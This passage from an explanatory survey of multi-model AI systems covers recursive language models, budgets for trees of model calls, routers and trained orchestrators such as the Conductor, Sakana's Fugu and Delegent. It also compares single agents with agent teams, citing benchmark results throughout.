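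One run by Qwen3-Coder on the pairs task, which cost $1.12, shows how a model can waste money after it has solved the problem. The model split a list of 787 trivia questions into batches of 100, had worker models label them, and found 131 users who met the condition. A short loop then stored every pair of those users in a variable, which the model could have returned as its answer. Instead, it checked the result, threw it away and started again, five times. It finally wrote its own answer, which was wrong.

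An appendix of negative results describes several related problems:

- The instructions written for GPT-5 made Qwen3-Coder start thousands of calls for basic tasks. The researchers added a warning to put about 200,000 characters into each call.
- Small models that weren't good at coding struggled, and a model that reasons at length before it answers sometimes ran out of output tokens.
- Runs were slow because the software made its calls one after another.
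- Models had trouble marking which text was the final answer, and sometimes submitted a plan instead. In the runs collected for training, the researchers had to correct 16% of turns for misusing one final-answer marker and 13% for misusing another.

Worker calls did not help everywhere. On the code task, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 without them and 56 with them, a difference of only five questions out of 50. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), a later replication from Apple, found the opposite, with scores of 53.8 without worker calls and 59.8 with them. GPT-5 did better with worker calls in the original experiment (62 against 58) but worse with them in the replication (59.5 against 65.2). Fifty questions are too few to settle which version is better at code.

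### Does the recursion itself help?

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason the method works. In their runs, GPT-5 did better without worker calls on the document and code tasks and only slightly worse on the counting task. Recursive runs also often scored below the plain model when the input fitted in the context window. However, their main comparison left out the pairs task, where the original study found some of the largest gains from worker calls, and Qwen3-Coder did better with the calls on all three tasks they included.

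They argue that the choice among several possible programs matters more. Their method, SRLM, runs the same question eight times and keeps the runs that reached the most common answer. In each run, the model states its confidence at every step, from just above 0 to 100. The system divides each confidence by 100, adds up the logarithms of the results, and multiplies the sum by the number of tokens the run produced. It then picks the run whose score is closest to zero. A run of 5,000 tokens with confidences of 90 and 80 scores about −1,643. A run of 8,000 tokens with two confidences of 95 scores about −821, so it is chosen despite being longer.

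This raised GPT-5's counting score from 53.0 to 65.5 and Qwen3-Coder's documents score from 37.1 to 59.7. The comparison holds running time constant, but eight runs use roughly eight times as many tokens as one. Some of the gain probably comes from the vote alone, though Alizadeh and colleagues report that all the signals together worked better than any single one.

The evidence on deeper recursion is mixed. GPT-5's score on pairs rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3, with little change in cost, but the task has only 20 queries. On code, GPT-5's score rose at depth 2 and fell back at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder mostly got worse with depth, except on documents.

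Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested recursion depths 1 and 2 with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The first task was to find a single phrase hidden in a long text, and both models did this perfectly without recursion. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. In one failed run, the system was asked for the "magic numbers" in the text and answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text.

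On the counting task, Kimi scored 86.6% alone, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek scored 0%, 42.1% and 33.7%, but the zero is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers and lost the marks for writing long explanations instead of using the required format. Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the fall from 85% to 70% represents only three questions. The counting inputs were at most 65,536 tokens long, half the length in the original study, and shorter inputs favour the plain models. The slowdown is still too large to be chance, and it is a good reason not to use recursion for a simple search.

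In theory, deep recursion can do more than shallow recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) examines which problems a model could solve if it made no mistakes and could call itself. With a context that grows polynomially with the input, a model that never calls itself can solve only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. Recursion with no fixed depth limit extends this to EXPTIME, the class solvable in exponential time. Recursion with a fixed depth limit adds nothing that a single model couldn't do by managing its context well, for example by summarising. The proof covers models whose working memory is their context, so it doesn't apply directly to a system that keeps data in an interpreter. In practice, errors can also build up with each level of recursion.

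### When the model writes the loop as well

In a recursive language model, the root writes the code for each turn, but an ordinary program still starts the next turn and adds the latest code and output to the context. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes that outer loop. The model's whole output is a program, and the surrounding software only runs it. The central operation is:

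```
self_call(text) = run(complete(text))
```

Here `complete` has the model continue a text, and `run` executes the result as a program. The model gets another turn only if its program includes a self-call and supplies the text for it; otherwise the run ends. The model can leave a long file out of that text once the file is no longer needed, or make several self-calls and compare the replies.

O'Connor defines an agent's state, at the moment it calls a model, as the prompt and the code waiting for the reply. In an ordinary agent, the fixed loop restricts which state can come next, for example to the old conversation plus the reply and a tool result. Under self-programmed execution, the model can move to any state, because every state is a program that the model could write as its reply. So the model could, in principle, set up any arrangement of calls that a computer can carry out. Self-programmed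 execution lets the model write what a programmer could otherwise write by hand.

In this design, the same text is both the program and the model's context. The second turn's program normally begins with the first turn's program, so running it would repeat the first turn's actions, such as sending an email. O'Connor therefore wrote SPELL, a dialect of Lisp in which only the last expression of a program can call a model or affect the outside world. Once the model adds a new expression, the old one stays in the text but no longer runs.

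GPT-5.4 had no training in SPELL and learned the language from instructions in its context. O'Connor compared GPT-5.4 using SPELL with the same model in the Codex coding agent. At high reasoning effort, SPELL solved 40 of the 80 command-line problems in Terminal-Bench, while Codex solved 43 at about twice the cost. On 300 software repairs, SPELL solved 171 and Codex 185. At medium effort, SPELL solved 171 of the repairs using 51 million tokens, and Codex solved 172 using 156 million. SPELL scored lower than Codex on questions about long texts (61.0% vs. 67.5%) and on tasks that involve operating apps (42.1% vs. 63.2%).

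These results are mostly about managing context, because the model almost never called other models. O'Connor found only two attempts to use workers, and both probably did harm. The model could write programs that call other models when a task required it. It correctly ran a sealed-bid auction among three copies of itself in all 8 trials, and a game of twenty questions in 7 of 8. In a harder version of these games, where copies run in the background while the program continues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. Newer models seem able to write programs that coordinate other models, but there is little evidence yet that they can identify when this is worthwhile.

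### How to limit calls and spending

A tree of calls grows quickly with depth. If every model above the lowest level starts *b* others, and the tree goes *d* levels below the root, the number of models is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup> = (*b*<sup>*d*+1</sup> − 1) / (*b* − 1).

| Calls started by each model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 |
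| 400 | 401 | 160,401 | 64,160,401 |

This counts each model once, but a model with its own interpreter usually takes several turns. A tree of depth 2 with 20 calls per model has 21 models with interpreters and 400 without. If the 21 take 30 turns each and the 400 take one, the tree needs 30 × 21 + 400 = 1,030 calls.

A limit on depth is easy to enforce. In the software that Zhang and colleagues used, a request for another recursive model at the maximum depth becomes a call to a plain one. The limit prevents endless recursion but allows any number of calls at each level, because the model writes the loop that determines *b*. At depth 1, a program that asked a worker about every pair in a list of 787 items would make 309,291 calls. If the program instead asked the worker to label the items in batches of 100, then formed the pairs in code, it would make about eight calls.

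Limits on time and turns help, but they can be loose. Alizadeh and colleagues allowed 30 steps per run and 600 seconds per step, so one run could last five hours. Separate limits for each worker are even looser. If every model may start 20 others, a tree of depth 3 can contain 8,421 models.

A firmer method is to give the whole tree one budget and send every model call through the same function, including the root's own turns:

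```
function ask(text, max_reply):
    most = input_price * tokens(text) + output_price * max_reply
    if calls_left == 0 or most > money_left: return "refused: limit reached"
    calls_left = calls_left - 1
    money_left = money_left - most
    reply = model(text, max_reply)
    money_left = money_left + most - actual_cost(text, reply)
    return reply
```

Before each call, the function sets aside the most that call could cost, and afterwards it returns the unused part. If it charged only after the reply, a hundred parallel calls could each pass the budget check and together exceed the budget. Suppose a run is limited to 500 calls, each using at most 10,000 input tokens at $0.25 per million and 500 output tokens at $2 per million. The run can then cost at most 500 × ($0.0025 + $0.001) = $1.75.

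The counters must be kept outside the interpreter, where the model's code can't change them. The system should also reserve enough money for one last call by the root. Otherwise, if a contracts run reaches its limit after 380 files, the root can't report any of the 380 records already paid for.

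## How does a system choose which model gets a subproblem?

Sending easy calls to cheap models gets more work done within a spending limit. In Gong's work on Structured Prompt Language, costs differed by a factor of 68 between model tiers. A developer can assign models in a fixed table, try a cheap model first, or train a model to choose. Some trained models also split the task and write the instructions for each part. The best of these methods have cut costs by more than half, but have been only a few points more accurate than the best single model.

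### Fixed tables

A routing table assigns each kind of task to one component:

```
read one contract           → small general model
transcribe a recording      → speech model
add or convert amounts      → code interpreter
anything else               → strong general model
```

If a programmer has already written the steps, a table can list the model for each one, and no model needs to classify anything. Structured Prompt Language can work this way, sending each query to a specialist model for its domain. Looking up a model in a table takes almost no computation, a newcomer can read the table, and replacing a model means editing one line.

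A table that assigns a model to each type of task has the weakness that its rows are coarse. The best model for coding, for example, depends on the kind of coding. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that builds orchestrators, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 leads by 78.2% to 74.6%. A table with a single row for coding would pick the weaker model on one of the two.

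### Cascades

A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer looks unreliable. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is an early example. Suppose a cheap call costs 1 and a strong call costs 20. If a test accepts 70% of the cheap answers, the average cost per request is

1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7,

which is about a third of the price of always using the strong model.

The system's accuracy depends on which of the cheap model's answers the test accepts. In an example with 1,000 requests, the cheap model gets 750 right and the strong model 900. The strong model is right on 98% of the requests that the cheap model gets right and on 66% of the others. The three tests below each accept 700 of the cheap model's answers, so they cost the same.

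| Acceptance test | Right among the 700 accepted | Right among the 300 passed on | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts no wrong answers | 700 | 214 | 914 |
| Accepts 50 wrong answers | 650 | 230 | 880 |
| Accepts at random | 525 | 270 | 795 |

With the perfect test, the cascade is slightly better than the strong model alone, because it keeps right answers to a few questions that the strong model would have got wrong. With the random test, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the strong model.

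The middle row is the most realistic. There, the cascade costs 13,000 units less than the strong model alone and makes 20 more mistakes, a saving of 650 units per extra mistake. The cascade is worth using if a mistake costs the user less than the price of 650 cheap calls.

If the test is a model call that costs 2, it also raises the average cost from 7 to 9. Savings depend on the price gap between the models too. If the cheap model cost 10 instead of 1, the cascade would save money only if the test accepted more than half of the answers. When the test rejects an answer, the request has to wait for both models.

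Cascades work well for software because a program can often run tests on the cheap model's code. The contract records are harder to check. A format check would accept the record that lists 1.1 million kronor as euros, so the program would not send that contract to the strong model.

### Trained routers

A router chooses a model before any of them has answered, so each request needs only one call. The possible gain is large if different models succeed on different questions. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models on SGI-Reasoning, a set of science questions that involve reading figures. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 42% right, but at least one of three models was right on 74% of the questions, and at least one of all the models tested was right on 89%. A router could reach 89% only if it picked a correct model every time there was one. Some of those right answers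 were probably luck, since several attempts by the same model would also cover more questions than a single attempt would.

An actual router, Prompt-to-leaderboard, did much worse. For each request, it predicts how often each model's answer would beat another model's, and picks the likely winner. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength *s* and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). A model of strength 3 would beat one of strength 1 three times in four. On 240 science questions, the router got 42.1% right, while always calling Gemini 3 Pro got 52.9% for about the same price ($5.39 against $5.97 for the whole test).

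The comparison put the router at a disadvantage because it can read only text and had to rely on whatever words a program could extract from the figures. It was also trained on preferences between answers, and the preferred answer is not always correct. Routing also needs a pool of models with different strengths. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) reports that routing among small models added overhead and brought limited gains.

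One way to improve a router is to let it choose again after each step. TRINITY, an earlier system from Sakana AI, does this with a small trained coordinator. At every turn, the coordinator picks a model and assigns it the role of thinker, worker or verifier, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. But TRINITY does not write separate instructions for each part of a task.

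### The Conductor

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a model to split a task, assign the pieces and write the briefs. The Conductor is small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it directs much larger models. For each question it writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists. In one example, the question asks for a program that counts certain stretches of a list, called subarrays. In simplified form, the plan is:

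```
workers  = [2, 0]
subtasks = ["Find an efficient way to count the subarrays",
            "Write that method as a Python program"]
access   = [[], ["all"]]
```

A program then carries out the steps in order. Model 2 receives the first subtask without any earlier answers. Model 0 receives the second subtask along with model 2's answer, and its reply becomes the final answer. The access lists determine how the workers are connected. If three steps have empty lists, three workers try independently, and a fourth step with access to "all" can compare their answers. If each step has access only to the one before it, the workers form a chain.

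The Conductor learned this by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward has three possible values:

- 0 if the program cannot read the three lists.
- 0.5 if it can read them but the final answer is wrong.
- 1 if the final answer is right.

For each question, the Conductor writes several plans. The training method scores each plan by subtracting the group's average reward from the plan's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the plans score about +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the two successful plans more likely and the other two less likely, with the strongest push against the unreadable plan, which earned 0. Nobody has to label which worker was the right choice or which brief was well written.

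The training set had 960 problems in maths, general knowledge, reasoning and programming, and training took 200 rounds. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that so little was enough because the workers were already strong. The workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller open models. The table compares the Conductor with GPT-5, which was the best worker overall, and with the best worker on each test. For the workers, Nielsen and colleagues used the highest scores they could find or produce.

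| Test | Conductor | GPT-5 | Best worker on that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 94.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 44.8 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 93.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 37.9 | 32.8 | 37.5 |
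| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Average | 77.3 | 74.8 | 75.8 |

The Conductor came first on every test, including the last three, which had no questions in its training set. But its average lead over GPT-5 was small, at 2.5 points. A fixed table that sent each test to its best worker would have averaged 75.8, so simple routing between tests could explain one point of that lead. Splitting the task, writing briefs and choosing workers question by question added about 1.5 points. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the lead was also 2.5 points, or less than one problem, averaged over repeated runs.

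A smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions, but its final scores were lower. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger version's better briefs. The Conductor also learned to use more steps on harder questions, although the reward included no penalty for extra calls. It averaged three steps per question, typically using one or two for MMLU and three or four for programming contests.

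### Fugu, a commercial orchestrator

Sakana AI began selling a service based on this research in June 2026. *Sakana Fugu*, the launch announcement, describes a service that comes in two versions and that customers call as if it were one model. The service chooses workers behind that interface, which is convenient but makes the system harder to oversee.

The standard version, Fugu, is a router that picks one worker for each input. A small language model processes the conversation so far, and an extra layer turns its internal state into one score per worker. Because the small model writes no text, the choice takes very little time. The trained part of the router has only about 19,500 parameters, according to *OpenFugu*, an outside reimplementation.

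To train it, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions with known answers. If worker *j* has an average reward of *r<sub>j</sub>* on a question, the router learns to choose it with probability

*p<sub>j</sub>* = exp(*r<sub>j</sub>*/τ) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*r<sub>k</sub>*/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the best worker is favoured. With τ = 0.1 and average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the three probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. The router thus learns that the second worker is nearly as good as the first, which a label naming only the winner would hide.

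Some models do well on single questions but are less reliable when they edit files or use tools. Sakana AI therefore trained the router further on complete coding jobs. It tested many random variations of the router's parameters on whole jobs and averaged the variations that completed the most. The router can now switch models during a job. On Terminal-Bench, it mostly used GPT-5.5 but called Claude Opus 4.8 at difficult points in debugging.

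Fugu Ultra is slower and follows the Conductor's design, with plans of up to five steps. Its workers include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and they can use tools. Within a plan, each worker sees only its own tool calls and whatever the access list allows. According to Sakana AI, the later workers would otherwise follow the first one's approach and add little. When the user sends a follow-up request, the workers can see the tool calls from earlier plans, so they don't have to find the same files again.

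| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
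| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |
| Average | 74.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

Sakana AI ran the tests of Fugu itself. For the single models it used the providers' own scores where they existed, so the scores don't always come from the same test set-up. Fugu Ultra beat the best single model on seven of the eleven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Its average is about 1.5 points higher than that of a hypothetical fixed table that assigns each test to the single model that scored best on it. The table has an unfair advantage, since it could only be made with all the scores known beforehand. The standard version of Fugu averages about a point less than the table, mostly because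 of SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored ten points less than Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may come from the simple coding agent that Sakana AI used for its own runs.

Sakana AI also had the systems improve the training program of a small language model over 123 experiments. On an error measure where lower is better, Fugu Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model averaged 0.9781. Each average comes from three runs, which differed from one another by more than the two averages did.

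The single models in the table are no longer the strongest, and Sakana AI has also replaced Fugu Ultra. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026) reports that the new Ultra was best or joint best against newer models on five of eight tests. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Claude Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. The new Ultra did not have Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra among its workers. These are again Sakana AI's own figures, and one of the five tests is internal to the company.

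The new Ultra scored 74.3 on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) cites a score of 68.4%, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, for a later single model, Claude Opus 5.5. The two scores come from different set-ups, but they suggest that an orchestrator can stay somewhat ahead of single models if its developer keeps updating the model pool. Fugu Max, the cheaper of the two September releases, uses many open and specialised models. Sakana AI says Fugu Max comes close to elite models at a half to a sixth of the cost.

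### Training with a cost limit

The Conductor's reward depends only on the format and the final answer, so a plan with five expensive calls earns as much as one with a single cheap call. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, include the cost. Their orchestrator also has 7 billion parameters. It can answer a simple question directly, or split a harder one and choose both a model and a type of action for each piece, such as running code or searching. A run that ends in a right answer earns

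1 − 0.1 × *c*,

where *c* goes from 0 for the cheapest recent runs to 1 for the most expensive. A run that ends in a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, and only for a well-formed plan. The most expensive right answer therefore earns 0.9, far more than any wrong answer, and the orchestrator can't gain by being cheap and wrong.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser design. Its reward is the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for a right answer, correct format, variety in the use of tools, and efficiency. The efficiency score starts to fall when a run exceeds its target for cost or length, and reaches zero at twice both targets. A wrong answer with full marks for everything else therefore earns 3 points, the same as a right answer that scores zero for efficiency and full marks for the rest. Both designs account for the cost of calls, but they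 treat an expensive right answer very differently.

Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% on 13 tests at about $0.10 per question. AgentOrchestra, the best of the other orchestration systems, averaged about 66% at $1.21. However, Cui and colleagues mostly compare routers and orchestrators with one another. Uno-Orchestra scored 69.2% on GPQA, although its pool included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 94.3% by itself in Sakana AI's table. The two results may come from different GPQA questions and answer-length limits, but the gap is too large to conclude that Uno-Orchestra beats the best model in its pool.

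During training, the orchestrator saw only labels such as "worker 1", which Cui and colleagues shuffled for each run. The most useful finding is that showing the models' real names to an earlier version of the orchestrator raised its cost from $0.16 to $0.82 per question, but raised its accuracy by less than one point in each subject. With the names visible, it relied on well-known expensive models even where cheaper ones would have done.

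Guo and colleagues also had to deal with the cost of training when they built SciOrch, a system for answering science questions. In SciOrch, an 8-billion-parameter model reads the question and its figures, then repeatedly either sends part of the problem to one of 16 commercial models or submits an answer. Every practice run requires paid calls, so they arrange the runs on each question as a tree, in which runs that begin with the same calls share them and each shared call is paid for only once. Each choice's score is its success rate minus the average success rate of all the choices at that point. For example, if there are two choices, and one leads to a right answer in three of four continuations and the other in one of four, their scores are +0.25 and −0.25.

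After training on 176 questions, SciOrch answered 56.7% of the 240 test questions correctly in its main run and averaged 55.2% over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro alone got 52.9%, so SciOrch's average lead is about five questions. SciOrch cost $10.42 for the whole test, less than having several models vote or debate but 75% more than Gemini 3 Pro alone. In an early experiment, Guo and colleagues added a penalty for the cost of calls, but it brought no meaningful savings. All the test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, so the results don't show how well SciOrch would handle other kinds of science question.

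### Leaving the strong model in charge

Delegent, which Gu and Lin built at the University of Waterloo, reverses the Conductor's arrangement. A frontier model (one of the strongest available) leads the whole task and gives easy work to a small model on the user's own hardware. Delegent runs inside Claude Code and routes calls with a fixed two-row table. A relay sends the main model's calls to the frontier model and the workers' calls to the small one. The frontier model decides when to start a worker, and nobody has to train a router.

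A short instruction explains the economics to the frontier model and tells it to delegate searching for relevant code and running tests, but to make code changes itself. The instruction asks for reports of at most 150 words. Because a report can be wrong, it tells the frontier model to check any fact its repair depends on. In search tasks, a program also checks that each quotation appears in the document the worker cites.

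The main experiments used GPT-6.1 Sol as the frontier model, with either Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. Each cell gives the number of tasks solved and the average charge for the frontier model.

| Tasks | GPT-6.1 Sol alone | With the 27B model | With the 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 repairs) | 46, $0.24 | 46, $0.11 | 47, $0.13 |
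| SWE-bench Pro (75 repairs) | 63, $0.62 | 63, $0.23 | 62, $0.27 |
| DeepSWE (50 long tasks) | 29, $2.11 | 29, $0.70 | 30, $0.71 |
| Search (694 questions) | 663, $0.091 | 663, $0.037 | not tested |

The cost of the frontier model fell by 67% on DeepSWE and by 59% on search. At commercial prices, the small 27B model would add about ten cents to a DeepSWE task, making the total saving 62%. The search result is good evidence that accuracy doesn't fall, but the coding samples are small, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

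Neither small model could have done the coding work alone. On 30 DeepSWE tasks, the 27B model solved five and the 2B model solved none. A cascade would therefore have sent nearly every task to the strong model after the small models had tried it and failed. Delegent can use such weak models because it gives them only narrow jobs.

The instruction accounts for about three-fifths of the saving, more than the 2B model does, because it also reduces the number of steps the frontier model takes itself. When the 2B model was used without the instruction, the number of DeepSWE tasks solved fell from 29 to 22.

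The savings depend on how much routine work can be delegated. On coding tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, delegation typically cut the cost by only 40%, and it increased the cost on 11% of them. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, it cut the cost by about three-quarters. The saving on DeepSWE also fell to 31% when Claude Opus 5.5 was in charge, because it plans before it acts and had fewer steps to delegate. Delegation also takes more time. With the 27B model, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

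Cai (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about search in *Think Big, Search Small*. A trained worker with 1.7 billion parameters matched the accuracy of a frontier model in the same role and used 37% fewer tokens. Cai recommends using the strong model to decide what to delegate.

Delegent and the Conductor both leave the hardest part to a frontier model, even though their designs seem contradictory. In the Conductor, a small model delegates short, difficult problems to frontier models. Delegent's tasks are long and involve a lot of searching and testing, but the frontier model still writes the code. In both cases, a system can use a weaker model for coordination or routine work, as long as a strong model handles the step where a weak one would fail.

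### What routers get wrong

A router usually estimates difficulty from the text of a request, before any model has tried it. A two-page amendment looks easier than a twenty-page contract, but it may redefine a term used throughout the main document. A model's general reputation can also mislead. GPT-5 was the best of the Conductor's workers on programming contests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on BigCodeBench. Letting the system choose again after seeing a result takes more calls, but it can correct a bad first guess. Nielsen and colleagues trained a second version of the Conductor that can call itself and revise its plan in this way. On BigCodeBench, this version moved work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0 with less than twice as many calls.

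Routers also go out of date when the pool of models changes. Fugu's router has one output per worker, so a new model needs a new output, and someone has to measure how well that model performs. Sakana AI says on its *Sakana Fugu* GitHub page that it keeps updating the pool and retraining its coordinators. A price cut can also make a router's choices wasteful, even if the models stay the same.

Training a router on changing pools of models makes it more flexible. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor further, giving it a random selection of workers for each question. When they then restricted it to open models, which it had rarely used before, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% in a test with equal limits for all models. But all of those workers had appeared in training. Yuan and colleagues report that their orchestrator also works with larger models that were absent from its training.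 Delegent avoids retraining, but the drop in savings with Claude Opus 5.5 shows that developers still have to measure again after changing models.

The most serious mistake is to treat an easy subproblem as unimportant. In the contracts example, copying an amount from a clause is easy, yet one wrong currency more than doubled the total. A router that chose by difficulty alone would send that clause to the cheapest model. The choice should also depend on how much harm an error would do. If the cheap model is wrong 3% of the time and the strong model 1%, using the strong model prevents an average of one error per 50 calls. Each call costs 19 units more, so preventing one error costs 950 units.

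For the contracts, this calculation favours the strong model. If the small model costs a third of a cent per contract, 950 units come to about €3, and a wrong penalty amount could easily cost the firm more. Sending all 400 contracts to the strong model would add only about €25. A cheap model makes more sense for millions of records, or where a later step will catch the error.

A system can also run the small model first and send only the records with the largest amounts to the strong model. This would catch the krona error, which made the amount look large, but not a penalty clause that the small model had missed, because that contract's record would show an amount of zero.

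## When does splitting a task beat giving it to one model?

A strong model with tools can often do a whole job by itself, which avoids the work of writing briefs and combining reports. Splitting has helped most in broad research, where several lines of enquiry can proceed separately, and has done the most harm on tasks where each step depends on the one before. In programming, teams of recent models have cost up to five times as much as single agents and, in most tests, have scored no better or only slightly better.

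### The arguments on each side

One reason to split a task is speed, because ten workers can read ten documents at once. Another is that each worker starts with an empty context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent adding a feature to a large program. The agent has to find out how an existing service handles logins and whether a function for formatting dates already exists. If it looks these up itself, every file it opens stays in its context, slows its later replies and raises the cost. A worker can read the same files and send back two lines. Splitting a task also lets each worker have a short list of specialist tools.

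A single agent has the whole conversation, including remarks that seemed unimportant when the user made them. A worker has only the information in its brief, and the orchestrator receives only what the worker reports. Every handoff also takes time and tokens. When something goes wrong, a developer with one agent has one set of instructions and one log to examine. Graham Neubig of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, argued in a 2024 post, *Don't Sleep on Single-Agent Systems*, that one strong model with general tools can compete with a team of specialists. He argued that such teams lose information between agents, cope badly with tasks that don't fit their structure, and take more work to maintain.

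Both arguments can be right about different tasks. Finding the expiry dates of 400 contracts suits splitting, because one contract's date rarely depends on another's. Renegotiating a single contract is better left to one model, because a concession in one clause changes what the firm should ask for in the next.

### A controlled comparison

Comparisons between teams and single agents often mix up several differences, such as better prompts or a larger budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the prompts, tools and total token budget the same and changed only the model and the way the agents were connected. They tested five arrangements:

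- **Single agent:** one model works through the task in a loop.
- **Independent:** several agents work in parallel without contact, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator gives work to the others over several rounds and combines the results.
- **Decentralized:** the agents message one another directly and debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but the workers can also message one another.

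The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was missing from two of the six benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The table gives average success rates in per cent for three of the arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
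| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9 | 62.1 | about 56 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts in web pages) | 31.8 | 31.9 | about 21 |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The decentralized arrangement did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench (66.4) and BrowseComp-Plus (34.7). No team beat the single agent on PlanCraft or SWE-bench. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average, with results ranging from 81% higher to 70% lower.

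The traces show why the finance and Minecraft results differ so much. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralized team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But every agent could already see the inventory, and looking up a recipe takes one call, so the first two workers added only messages. In the finance tasks, a single agent searched for merger news, then company filings, and covered neither in much depth. A team could assign regulatory news, filings and the effects on operations to separate workers, who didn't have to wait for one another.

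The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also remove one of the main reasons for using a team, which is to handle more text than one model can take in. Trials used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens, which fits easily into one context window, so the study can't show how much workers help when a task exceeds that window. The results for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are also imprecise, because each combination ran on only 20 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

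Kim and colleagues also tested mixes of strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, centralized teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. As with the Conductor and Delegent, the strong model probably helped most on the hardest part of the task, which in web research is the workers' reading.

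### Predicting which arrangement will work

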